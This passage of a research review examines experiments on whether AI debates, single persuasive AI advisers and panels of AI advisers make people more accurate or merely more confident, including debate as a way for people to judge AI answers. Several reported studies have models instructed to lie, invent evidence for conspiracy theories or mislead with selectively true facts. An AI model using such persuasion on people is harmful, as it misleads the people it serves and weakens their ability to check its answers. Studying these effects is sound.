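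People answered 50.6% of questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of new questions correctly afterwards. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to carry over, because 58.4% is almost identical to the 57.6% that judges reached on the question actually debated. But given the margin of error, the true difference between those two figures could be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and 58.4% is not reliably different from guessing, so the benefit may have carried over fully or not at all. The new question may also have been easier or harder than the old one.

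As before, most of the gain came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 31.3% on the first question to 47.9% on the new one. The accuracy of people with the right general belief fell from 73.2% to 70.7%.

Average confidence was 53.1 on the first question and 57.1 on the new one, an increase that chance could explain (p = .075). It had risen by almost 10 points when people returned to the question they had just read about. This hints that much of the added confidence is specific to that question and doesn't extend to the topic or to people's judgment in general. The larger increase may also arise because people who answer the same question twice want to stand by their first answer.

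### Discussion after the debate

In their remaining two experiments, Carro and colleagues added a discussion after the debate. In one, two to four people who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. A researcher encouraged everyone to take part but stayed neutral. In the other, each person talked with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. The researchers did not tell participants whom or what they were talking to. Participants did not have to agree in either experiment, and afterwards each gave a third answer and confidence rating.

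| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discussion among people** | | | |
| Accuracy | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Confidence | 56.3 | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 4.3 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| **Discussion with two AI models** | | | |
| Accuracy | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Confidence | 63.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 13.0 | 16.8 | 19.0 |

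When people talked to each other in a chat room, their confidence rose by another 5 points, but their accuracy did not improve. Only about one in ten changed their answer, and slightly more of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Among people who had started with the wrong general belief, accuracy was 48% both before and after the discussion, while confidence rose from 62.8 to 68.2.

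The discussion with AI models exposed people to a second disagreement between AI systems straight after the first. Their confidence rose by another 5 points, while their accuracy rose by about 3 points, which was not significant. Over the whole experiment, people became almost 13 points more confident but fewer than 7 points more accurate, and the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The two rounds of AI disagreement therefore left people more overconfident than they were at the start.

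These results limit the favourable reading of the main experiment. Confidence and accuracy both rose when people first saw the arguments, but when they went over the same dispute again, confidence kept rising while accuracy improved little or not at all. Carro and colleagues compare the effect to consultancy, where confidence also grew without better judgment. Answering a third time may also have raised confidence by itself. A group that answered three times with no discussion in between would test this.

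### Spectators, trust and a missing comparison group

All of these participants were judges, and some had reasons to pay attention beyond having to choose an answer. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification, and many of their judges questioned the debaters. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Experiments on judges can't show how a spectator would react to coming across two chatbots arguing in a video. The spectator might become less confident than a judge, having never had to commit to an answer, or more confident, having never looked for mistakes.

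The experiments also provide little evidence about trust in the systems. They mainly measure people's answers and their confidence in those answers. In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants saw the speakers labeled only as Debater 1 and Debater 2. To measure trust, researchers would need to ask people how reliable they consider AI systems, both before and after the debate, and whether they would rely on one for a new question.

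It is also unclear how much of the added confidence comes from the disagreement itself. Debate judges always saw the case for the right answer, while consultancy judges saw it only when their consultant was assigned to argue for it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, two debaters with three turns each could write up to 600 words in total, while a consultant could write up to 300. Debate judges read a finished transcript, but consultancy judges took part in a live conversation. Debate judges were also paid more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy or confidence.

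A better comparison would give one group the debate and another an equally long, neutral summary of the same facts. A third group would answer twice and read nothing in between. If confidence rose as much after the summary as after the debate, the increase would come from the information rather than from watching a disagreement. The closest result that Carro and colleagues mention is from *Argumentative Experience* (Shi and colleagues, 2024), which compared debates among AI-generated personas with a conventional presentation of retrieved information. The debates did not change people's beliefs any more than the conventional presentation did, although they seemed to somewhat protect people who were strongly prone to bias.

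## Experiments with a single persuasive AI: is it the disagreement that raises confidence?

People's confidence can rise without disagreement between AI systems. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it rose more after consultancy, with a single AI, than after debate, although accuracy improved only after debate. An opposing AI could still strengthen or weaken the effect. Experiments with a single AI help show what else in an exchange makes people more confident.

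### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

People answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. A helpful adviser defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation the adviser always contradicted the person's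 original answer.

The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means they learned the right answer after each question.

| Fifth question | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person very unsure, feedback (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Person very unsure, no feedback (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
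| Person sure and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Person sure and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Same, but a one-line message, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Same, but a one-line message, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

The last four rows come from the third experiment, with 420 people. The fifth question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the AI adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one. After four conversations, 67% of people who had learned the right answers along the way followed an adviser with a perfect record, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, people were no less likely to follow the adviser that had always been wrong (48%) than the one with a perfect record (38%), and chance could explain the difference.

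Even without feedback, people in the second experiment estimated that the helpful adviser made incorrect statements less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first experiment, people who knew the unhelpful adviser's record had little trust in it, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed its advice on the last question.

The first experiment also shows that confidence can rise a lot without accuracy improving. On the fifth question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%. Some of this rise would have happened without the AI, because the researchers picked questions on which people had given unusually low confidence ratings, and such ratings tend to be higher the second time. But average confidence across all the questions was only about 65%, so that tendency alone probably can't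 explain a rise to 76%.

Confidence doesn't always rise, either. In the third experiment, people began 95% sure of a right answer and were 81% sure of whatever answer they gave at the end. How much an exchange raises confidence, with one AI or two, will depend partly on how sure people were beforehand. Judges in the debate experiments mostly started near the middle of the scale, so their confidence had plenty of room to rise.

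These experiments had no group that answered again without advice, and they did not pay participants for right answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that had a comparison group and paid some participants for right answers. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and the share of people who admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people who used the AI raised their accuracy only to 16% and the share who admitted they didn't know only to 8%.

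### Whether the truth has an advantage

Someone who talks to an unopposed AI has only their own knowledge to check it against. In Jones and colleagues' data, that knowledge helped mainly when people were already confident. The researchers pooled conversations in which the AI contradicted the person and its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The AI won 81% of these when it defended the truth and 71% when it defended a falsehood. The researchers estimated that this gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for people who had been 90% sure.

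Most of that difference came from people who were both right and sure of it. Among people who were right, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The people who best resisted a false claim were therefore those who least needed advice, because they were already confident in the right answer. Confidence was also a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

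The AI's reasons did give people some useful information. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI changed people's minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For one-line messages that only named an answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. People could apparently detect some false arguments, but had no way to detect a false answer given without an argument.

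In the fourth experiment, the AI adviser was now GPT-5, and some people had another participant as their adviser instead. The AI got its way in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. On the last question, people followed a consistently helpful AI 90% of the time and a mixed one 55% of the time, while a human adviser's record made little difference (51% and 45%). Humans were also worse at defending falsehoods. They succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI.

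Special trust in machines does not explain all of this. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often. Nobody told participants who was advising them, and those with human advisers guessed no better than chance. Believing that the adviser was an AI made no detectable difference to how often participants followed its advice.

### Conspiracy theories, correction and accuracy

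Those questions were mostly puzzles in which people had little personal stake. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that people already had. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against it. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued for it with invented evidence.

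On average the effects were smaller but went equally far in both directions. In the first study, with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard GPT-4o, the changes were 11.9 and 12.9 points. Very large changes did favour the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. (A fall in belief is not the same as a rise in confidence. Someone who moves from 55 to 43 has changed sides but is about as unsure as before.)

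The first study also measured trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by 0.52 points after the AI had argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it had argued against it. This difference is tiny, and it didn't hold up when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions. In that analysis, trust was slightly higher among people whom the AI had argued out of the theory. More importantly, trust rose in both groups. Even people whom the AI had just misled trusted AI more than before, presumably because they didn't yet know it had misled them.

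Participants then saw a notice that the AI had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10.

This is the closest these studies come to adding an opponent, and the result is encouraging for debate because a second AI could undo what the first had done. But the notice gave the second AI a large advantage that it wouldn't have in a debate, where each side accuses the other and nobody tells the judge which accusation is true.

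Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. Its conversations in favour of conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model.

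Accuracy did not remove the effect altogether. In the first study, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 points. This is possible because an AI can mislead people with true statements, for example by mentioning a suspicious fact and leaving out the ordinary explanation.

In the fourth study, the effect on belief depended on the model. When the researchers told the models to promote a theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and chance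 could explain the increase.

### Length, wording and the label "AI"

In all of these conversations, facts, length and tone changed together. In earlier work with older models, Steyvers and colleagues varied length and tone separately. They took a model's answers and generated nine versions of the reply to each question, combining a long explanation, a short one or none with one of three openings: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34.

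Both changes affected how likely people thought the answer was to be correct. Replies that began with "I am sure" raised confidence at every length, on top of the effect of longer explanations described in the first section. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers better (AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78) than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations (about 0.59 to 0.60). When the researchers kept only the ratings of replies whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

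Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found something similar with a newer model, DeepSeek's R1. They gave recent school-leavers difficult exam problems with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 57.3% of the answers without an explanation and 66.0% with one that defended the answer. Unlike in the earlier study, explanations also seemed to make people slightly better at judging the answers (58.3% accuracy, compared with 53.8% without them). Each group had only 25 people, so this is a loose replication at best.

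People may also read more certainty into an AI's answer than its words express. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people observed another agent's choices. In most of them, the agent decided which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern, and observers rated how confident it seemed. In the first experiment, the average rating was 54 out of 100 when people thought the agent was a robot and 46 when they thought it was a person, although its behaviour followed the same rules in both cases. Faster answers also seemed more confident, so chatbots that reply almost at once may seem more confident too.

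The difference was smaller for a general-knowledge task, 63 against 59, and disappeared overall when the agent had to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that the difference came from beliefs about what machines are good at. To test this, they first showed people one algorithm that got 79% of its choices right and another that got 54%. The two then performed equally well, but people still thought the first seemed more confident. In a separate experiment, people changed their own choices more often on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

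These ratings measure how confident the AI seemed, and an observer can think an AI is very sure but wrong. Still, the ratings suggest that an AI may not need emphatic language to sound certain.

### What an opponent could counter

The single-AI experiments point to at least three possible causes of a rise in confidence after a debate. People may have received more information, read more text, or heard somebody assert an answer fluently.

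New information can be a good reason to become more confident. If it is true and relevant, accuracy should rise too. The gap between true and false advice in Jones and colleagues' conversations suggests that some of the AI's influence came from such information. An opponent is best placed to counter false or selective information, because it can deny an invented fact or supply the ordinary explanation that the other side left out. Supplying what was left out matters because a fact-checker who checked each claim in the conspiracy conversations separately could have passed many of the misleading claims. But the opponent must know about the omission, and the judge must be able to see that it matters.

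An opponent usually adds text and can do little to offset the effect of length, so if length were the main cause, debates should raise confidence more than consultancies do. Carro and colleagues found the opposite. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations with more messages were no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because people could choose when to stop.

Fluent assertion falls somewhere in between. When two AI systems sound equally certain of opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, and an attentive judge should realise that sounding certain proves little. The judge may then look harder at the reasons, or may just prefer the more fluent debater. Liu and colleagues found that presentation shifted verdicts in detective-story debates, which suggests that some people are swayed this way. A debater who admits doubt might even be at a disadvantage, since "I am not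 sure" strongly lowered confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same arguments with and without a dispute. Palod and colleagues came closest. One of their groups read arguments for and against the model's answer, presented together without debaters. This group accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 58.0% among people who read only the defence and 54.2% among those who saw no explanation. Overall, the group accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw the answer alone. In this small sample, reading both sides without a debate removed the extra acceptance that a one-sided explanation had produced.

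Among people who read the model's full, one-sided reasoning, acceptance was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the gap was the same for people who read both sides. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided version really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided version seemed to help by making people warier of wrong answers, but the groups were so small that even the 11-point difference from the one-sided defence could be chance.

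A proper test would add a fourth group to the comparison proposed in the previous section, between people who read a debate, a neutral summary or nothing. This group would read a single AI setting out the same points for and against in its own voice. All three texts would contain the same claims and be about equally long. None would end with a verdict, since that would add a claim the others lacked.

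Each participant would see one question and give a probability for each answer before and after reading. If confidence rose more after the dispute than after the single voice or the summary, the researchers could attribute the difference to the disagreement. If it rose more after both the dispute and the single voice than after the summary, that would suggest assertion raises confidence. To test whether length matters, they could give some participants a summary padded to twice the length with no new facts.

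The study would have to be large. If the changes in people's confidence have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, it would need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two versions. Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment had 92.

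## Experiments with several AI advisers that agree or disagree

Some products already let people compare answers from several AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, mention TeamAI, which sends one prompt to several language models and displays their replies side by side. The models don't respond to each other, so users can see when the models disagree but don't see them argue.

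Experiments with several AI advisers often use the judge-adviser design, in which people answer a question before and after seeing advice, much as they did in the debate experiments. Researchers can use the first answer to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

Unlike debaters with assigned sides, advisers on a panel disagree because they have reached different conclusions, so agreement among a large majority can be a good reason for confidence.

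### Panels of one, three and five

In Tsuchiya and Baba's main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, they predicted whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

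The advisers were decision trees, small prediction programs that each weighed the details of a case differently. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o turned the three details that counted most in each prediction into a short explanation. Participants read advice from one, three or five trees and had to pick out the details each explanation stressed, which made it hard to skip the reading.

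Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the speed dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one, so even with three advisers the typical participant did worse than someone who copied a single adviser every time. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

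Confidence rose in most groups, but there was little sign that bigger panels raised it more. How the panel voted mattered much more than its size. The table shows averages across the three tasks, calculated here from the separate results, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 6. The last two columns show how often people switched to the majority's side when it opposed their first answer.

| Panel's vote | Change in confidence | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
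|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | +0.44 | 68% | 68% |
| 2–1 | −0.22 | 38% | 33% |
| 5–0 | +0.42 | 77% | 59% |
| 4–1 | +0.13 | 53% | 46% |
| 3–2 | −0.39 | 26% | 27% |

People with a single adviser switched to its answer 46% of the time when it was right and 41% when it was wrong.

Confidence followed the size of the majority, as it should if people treat votes as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba write that even one dissenting AI can make people more cautious. This was clear in panels of three, where confidence fell on all three tasks after a 2–1 vote. But when one adviser out of five dissented, confidence didn't change significantly on any task. People seem to have responded to the size of the dissent, not just its presence. The experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, but answering twice can't easily explain why confidence rose after some votes and fell after others.

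Some of the extra confidence was justified, because unanimous panels really were more accurate than divided ones. The vote helped people decide in which cases to rely on the advice. It did much less to help them notice when a given majority was wrong. Faced with three advisers who all disagreed with them, people gave way 68% of the time whether the advisers were right or wrong. (The gap looks larger for panels of five, but all five trees were rarely wrong together, so that figure is noisy.)

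A narrow majority is as reliable as a single adviser when the advisers' errors are independent, but people treated narrow majorities as less reliable. They switched less often than people with one adviser, and their confidence usually fell. They may have been right to be cautious, because the trees had learned from the same data and their errors were probably not independent. A case that split the trees almost evenly may have been close to unpredictable.

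People's accuracy improved on all three tasks after 4–1 votes, but on none after 3–2 votes. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, which some participants did complain of. But even without confusion, people would have gained nothing from 3–2 votes if the majority's advice was hardly better than their own judgment.

Social pressure could also have made people follow a unanimous panel. A few participants described it, including one who "felt I had to go along" with the majority, but most reported very little. When Tsuchiya and Baba asked whether the AI had seemed pushy, the group averages were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0–6 scale. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. In a second study, another 88 people saw panels of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone, and followed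 them no more often than the plain panels.

### Agreement that carries no information

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had good reason to trust unanimous panels, which were more accurate. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that reason in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave everyone an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications together. Half of the participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

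The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right. The table shows how people still responded to agreement.

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
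| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Partial verdicts disagreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the two verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more often and caught fewer of its mistakes. Their accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points, but only because the AI was right 75% of the time. The same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time (calculated from the table).

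Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they could not discover that agreement was no sign of accuracy here. In ordinary life, it is usually reasonable to trust two matching assessments more than one, but both of these came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. People would need to allow for this outside the laboratory too, whenever a product presents several verdicts from one model as if they were separate opinions.

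Seeing the partial verdicts disagree had almost no effect, although 2–1 votes had lowered people's confidence in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. One possible reason is that people in the used-car experiment also saw an overall verdict. Because there were only two possible answers, it always matched one of the conflicting partial verdicts, so people could assume that the AI had already resolved the conflict. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to resolve disagreements themselves. Mishra and colleagues suggest other explanations: the display did not indicate that a conflict might be a warning, and the photograph verdicts tended towards "reasonable", so a clash with the specifications may not have seemed to mean much.

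Some participants also saw written explanations, which raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who rejected wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. When the partial verdicts clashed, one explanation described the car's condition and another its specifications, but neither covered the reasons for the opposite verdict.

### An ally for a wrong answer

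An adviser can also agree with the person. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On some questions, a team first chose its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with their confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The 16 AI systems came from an open competition, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

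Overall, the teams used the advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. By the researchers' count, teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI.

This figure rose to 64.5% when one of the two AIs had confirmed the team's mistake. A wrong answer that one AI had supported was very hard to correct, even though the other AI had the right one.

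Agreement between the AIs also strongly affected whether teams switched answers. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed and one was right. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share of teams that gave up a correct one rose from 1.7% to more than 10%.

Gor and colleagues observed these matches and did not control which answers the AIs gave. When a team and an AI make the same mistake, the question is probably misleading, and the players might have kept their answer even without the AI's support. The rise to 64.5% is so large that the confirmation probably contributed, but the study can't establish how much.

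The result also suggests that people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment may have resisted 2–1 majorities because they had an ally, not because the advisers disagreed. The questions had only two possible answers, so whenever the majority opposed a person, the dissenting adviser agreed with that person. Questions with three or more possible answers would help separate these explanations, because the dissenter could then disagree with both the person and the majority.

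The quiz players got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. When the two AIs gave different answers and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later, after they had been able to watch how each AI performed. The confidence scores were little help, because players who relied on them to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams that saw them were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

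### Second opinions

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in an adviser whom an AI had just supported or contradicted, whereas the used-car and quiz experiments measured whether people followed the AI's advice. The researchers offered 135 American adults an online stress-management session with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which agreed or disagreed.

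When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible but also thought the doctor lazier. When it disagreed, they saw more uncertainty in the medical advice, and this in turn lowered their trust in the doctor. (Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the university's news article, links laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's own abstract links it to agreement.)

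According to Penn State, these effects occurred only among people who found Dr. Alex more human-like, which more than half of the participants did. CareBot's disagreement also raised more doubt among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The loss of trust might be smaller when two openly artificial systems disagree, because someone who thinks of both advisers as machines may have less reason to let one overrule the other.

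The experiment can't show whether the loss of trust was justified, because nobody knew whether the therapy suited a given participant. A well-founded objection can be a good reason to trust a doctor less, but CareBot's opinion depended only on the participant's experimental group.

The timing of a second opinion may matter as well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra and colleagues cite *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) for the finding that people relied less on an AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. As a result, they rejected some correct advice along with the wrong advice. The 2024 study also found that people followed less wrong advice, without rejecting more correct advice, when they could choose whether to ask for the second opinion and it agreed with the AI fairly often.

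The researchers tentatively suggest that people tended to ask for a second opinion when the AI was wrong. If so, people could sense errors well enough to benefit from a disagreement, provided they could choose when to seek a second opinion. The two sources also often agreed, which would have protected people from being talked out of good advice by a bad second opinion.

### When one model contradicts itself

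A single AI can also contradict itself, within one answer or across several. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how 308 people responded to answers from an invented assistant called Theta. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

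Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time after these explanations and 83.3% after consistent ones. With no explanation, they accepted wrong answers about 73% of the time (calculated from the separate results with and without links to sources). A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect that an explanation usually has. Nineteen people wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself.

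Even so, about seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Checking the Brazil answer takes only a little arithmetic, so many presumably didn't check. The evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by accident on just three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether a contradiction would also make people reject correct answers.

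Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, studied disagreement between GPT-4's answers to the same question. They showed 19 people at Harvard, almost all graduate students, a single answer and two sets of ten answers, one of which had coloured highlighting to make the answers easier to compare. Trust, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between one answer and ten, but a study this small could have detected only a large effect.

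In interviews, participants interpreted the same kind of variation in opposite ways. One saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the differing answers made the model seem "really knowledgeable", whether or not every fact was true. A third, who wanted advice on balancing work and life, trusted the longer list more because it always contained something to approve of, which made it easier to find support for an existing view.

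Consistent answers could be just as misleading. One participant said that if the model always gave the same main answer, there would be no need to check Google. But in the logic puzzle, the question was which of three women had an elder brother, and eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce began by wrongly naming Keira, who was the oldest in her family.

### Split votes and argued disagreements

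Agreement made people more willing to follow wrong advice in the panel, used-car and quiz experiments. The effects of disagreement varied more. Disagreement lowered confidence after narrow votes and trust in a human-like doctor, but it had almost no effect on judgments of used cars, and at least one user took it as a sign of knowledge. This may be because disagreement can mean different things. If advisers give several different answers to a logic puzzle, most of those answers are wrong, whereas different suggestions for balancing work and life may all be reasonable.

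None of these findings suggests that merely seeing AI systems disagree generally makes people more confident in an answer. In Tsuchiya and Baba's measurements, which are the clearest, average confidence fell after narrow votes by 4 to 7% of the length of the scale. By contrast, in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate between two AI systems became about 9 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions and scales were too different to compare the sizes of these changes directly.

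A likely reason is that a debate gives people grounds for choosing one answer over another. A person who sees a 3–2 vote learns that at least two advisers are wrong, but not which ones. A debate may also show them why one answer is wrong, or at least include a fact that seems to settle the matter. If so, the confidence people gain from debates comes mainly from the arguments, despite the disagreement.

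Each adviser's vote in Tsuchiya and Baba's study came with a short explanation, but reading these reasons did not keep confidence from falling. Each explanation described only what had led to one prediction, and no adviser replied to another. Replies may be what helps people choose, since they show which points an opponent can answer, but no experiment described here tested the effect of replies alone.

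The study by Palod and colleagues suggests that reasons can help even without replies. Among people who doubted they could solve a problem themselves, arguments for and against the AI's answer helped more than any other kind of explanation. This result is tentative because the groups were small. People can also become more accurate without becoming more confident.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied something closer to an exchange. They had 127 people discuss a factual statement and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. After each of four rounds, participants again reported their opinion and confidence. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third group began like the second, but one supporter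 changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On the factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and slowest and least when only one did. Midway through, people facing three opponents were also more confident than those facing one. Their confidence grew quickly even though the agents contradicted their initial opinions, presumably because many of them adopted the agents' view and then felt sure of it. The pattern was much weaker for questions of values.

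The group whose supporters changed sides is especially relevant to debate. Its confidence rose later and ended higher than in the group where the split remained. Lee and Lee suggest that watching agents come to agree can feel like evidence building up, even if the agents have added none. But some participants became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explaining why, or thought that agents repeating each other were applying coordinated pressure. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and found the lone dissenter more independent.

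Lee and Lee report how far opinions moved but not whether they moved towards the truth, so the added confidence may not have been justified. An earlier study, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), also found that talking with several agents shifted people's opinions and made them feel more pressure to side with the majority. Younger participants were more easily influenced.

Designers can choose how much of a disagreement to show users. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that AI advisers could debate among themselves first, then present either a consensus or a summary of the arguments on each side. They also warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase over-reliance. The consensus looks riskier than the summary because users would see only an agreed answer, the kind of signal that people in these experiments followed most readily. They wouldn't learn how close the argument had been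 or whether the winning side had better evidence.

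## Research on human disputes: two-sided messages, opposing experts and public debates

If AI advisers debated in private and then summarized both sides for users, users would read two opposing cases from a single source. Persuasion researchers have studied messages like this for decades, usually with a human speaker who wants the audience to accept one of the two conclusions. Other researchers have studied mock jurors who hear opposing experts, readers of news stories that quote both sides, and viewers of televised arguments. Most of these studies measured whether people changed their minds or trusted the speakers, and far fewer measured whether people reached the correct conclusion.

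### One speaker who presents both sides

A one-sided message contains only arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also includes objections to it. Suppose a company that sells heat pumps admits that they cost more to install than gas boilers. Researchers call the message refutational if the company answers this objection, for example by adding that lower bills will make up the difference within eight years, and non-refutational if it doesn't.

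In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen, Hale and colleagues compared the three types of message using 17 different messages. Messages that raised and refuted objections persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages, and then messages that raised an objection without answering it. Allen's larger meta-analysis in 1991 and O'Keefe's in 1999, which covered 107 studies, supported the same ranking.

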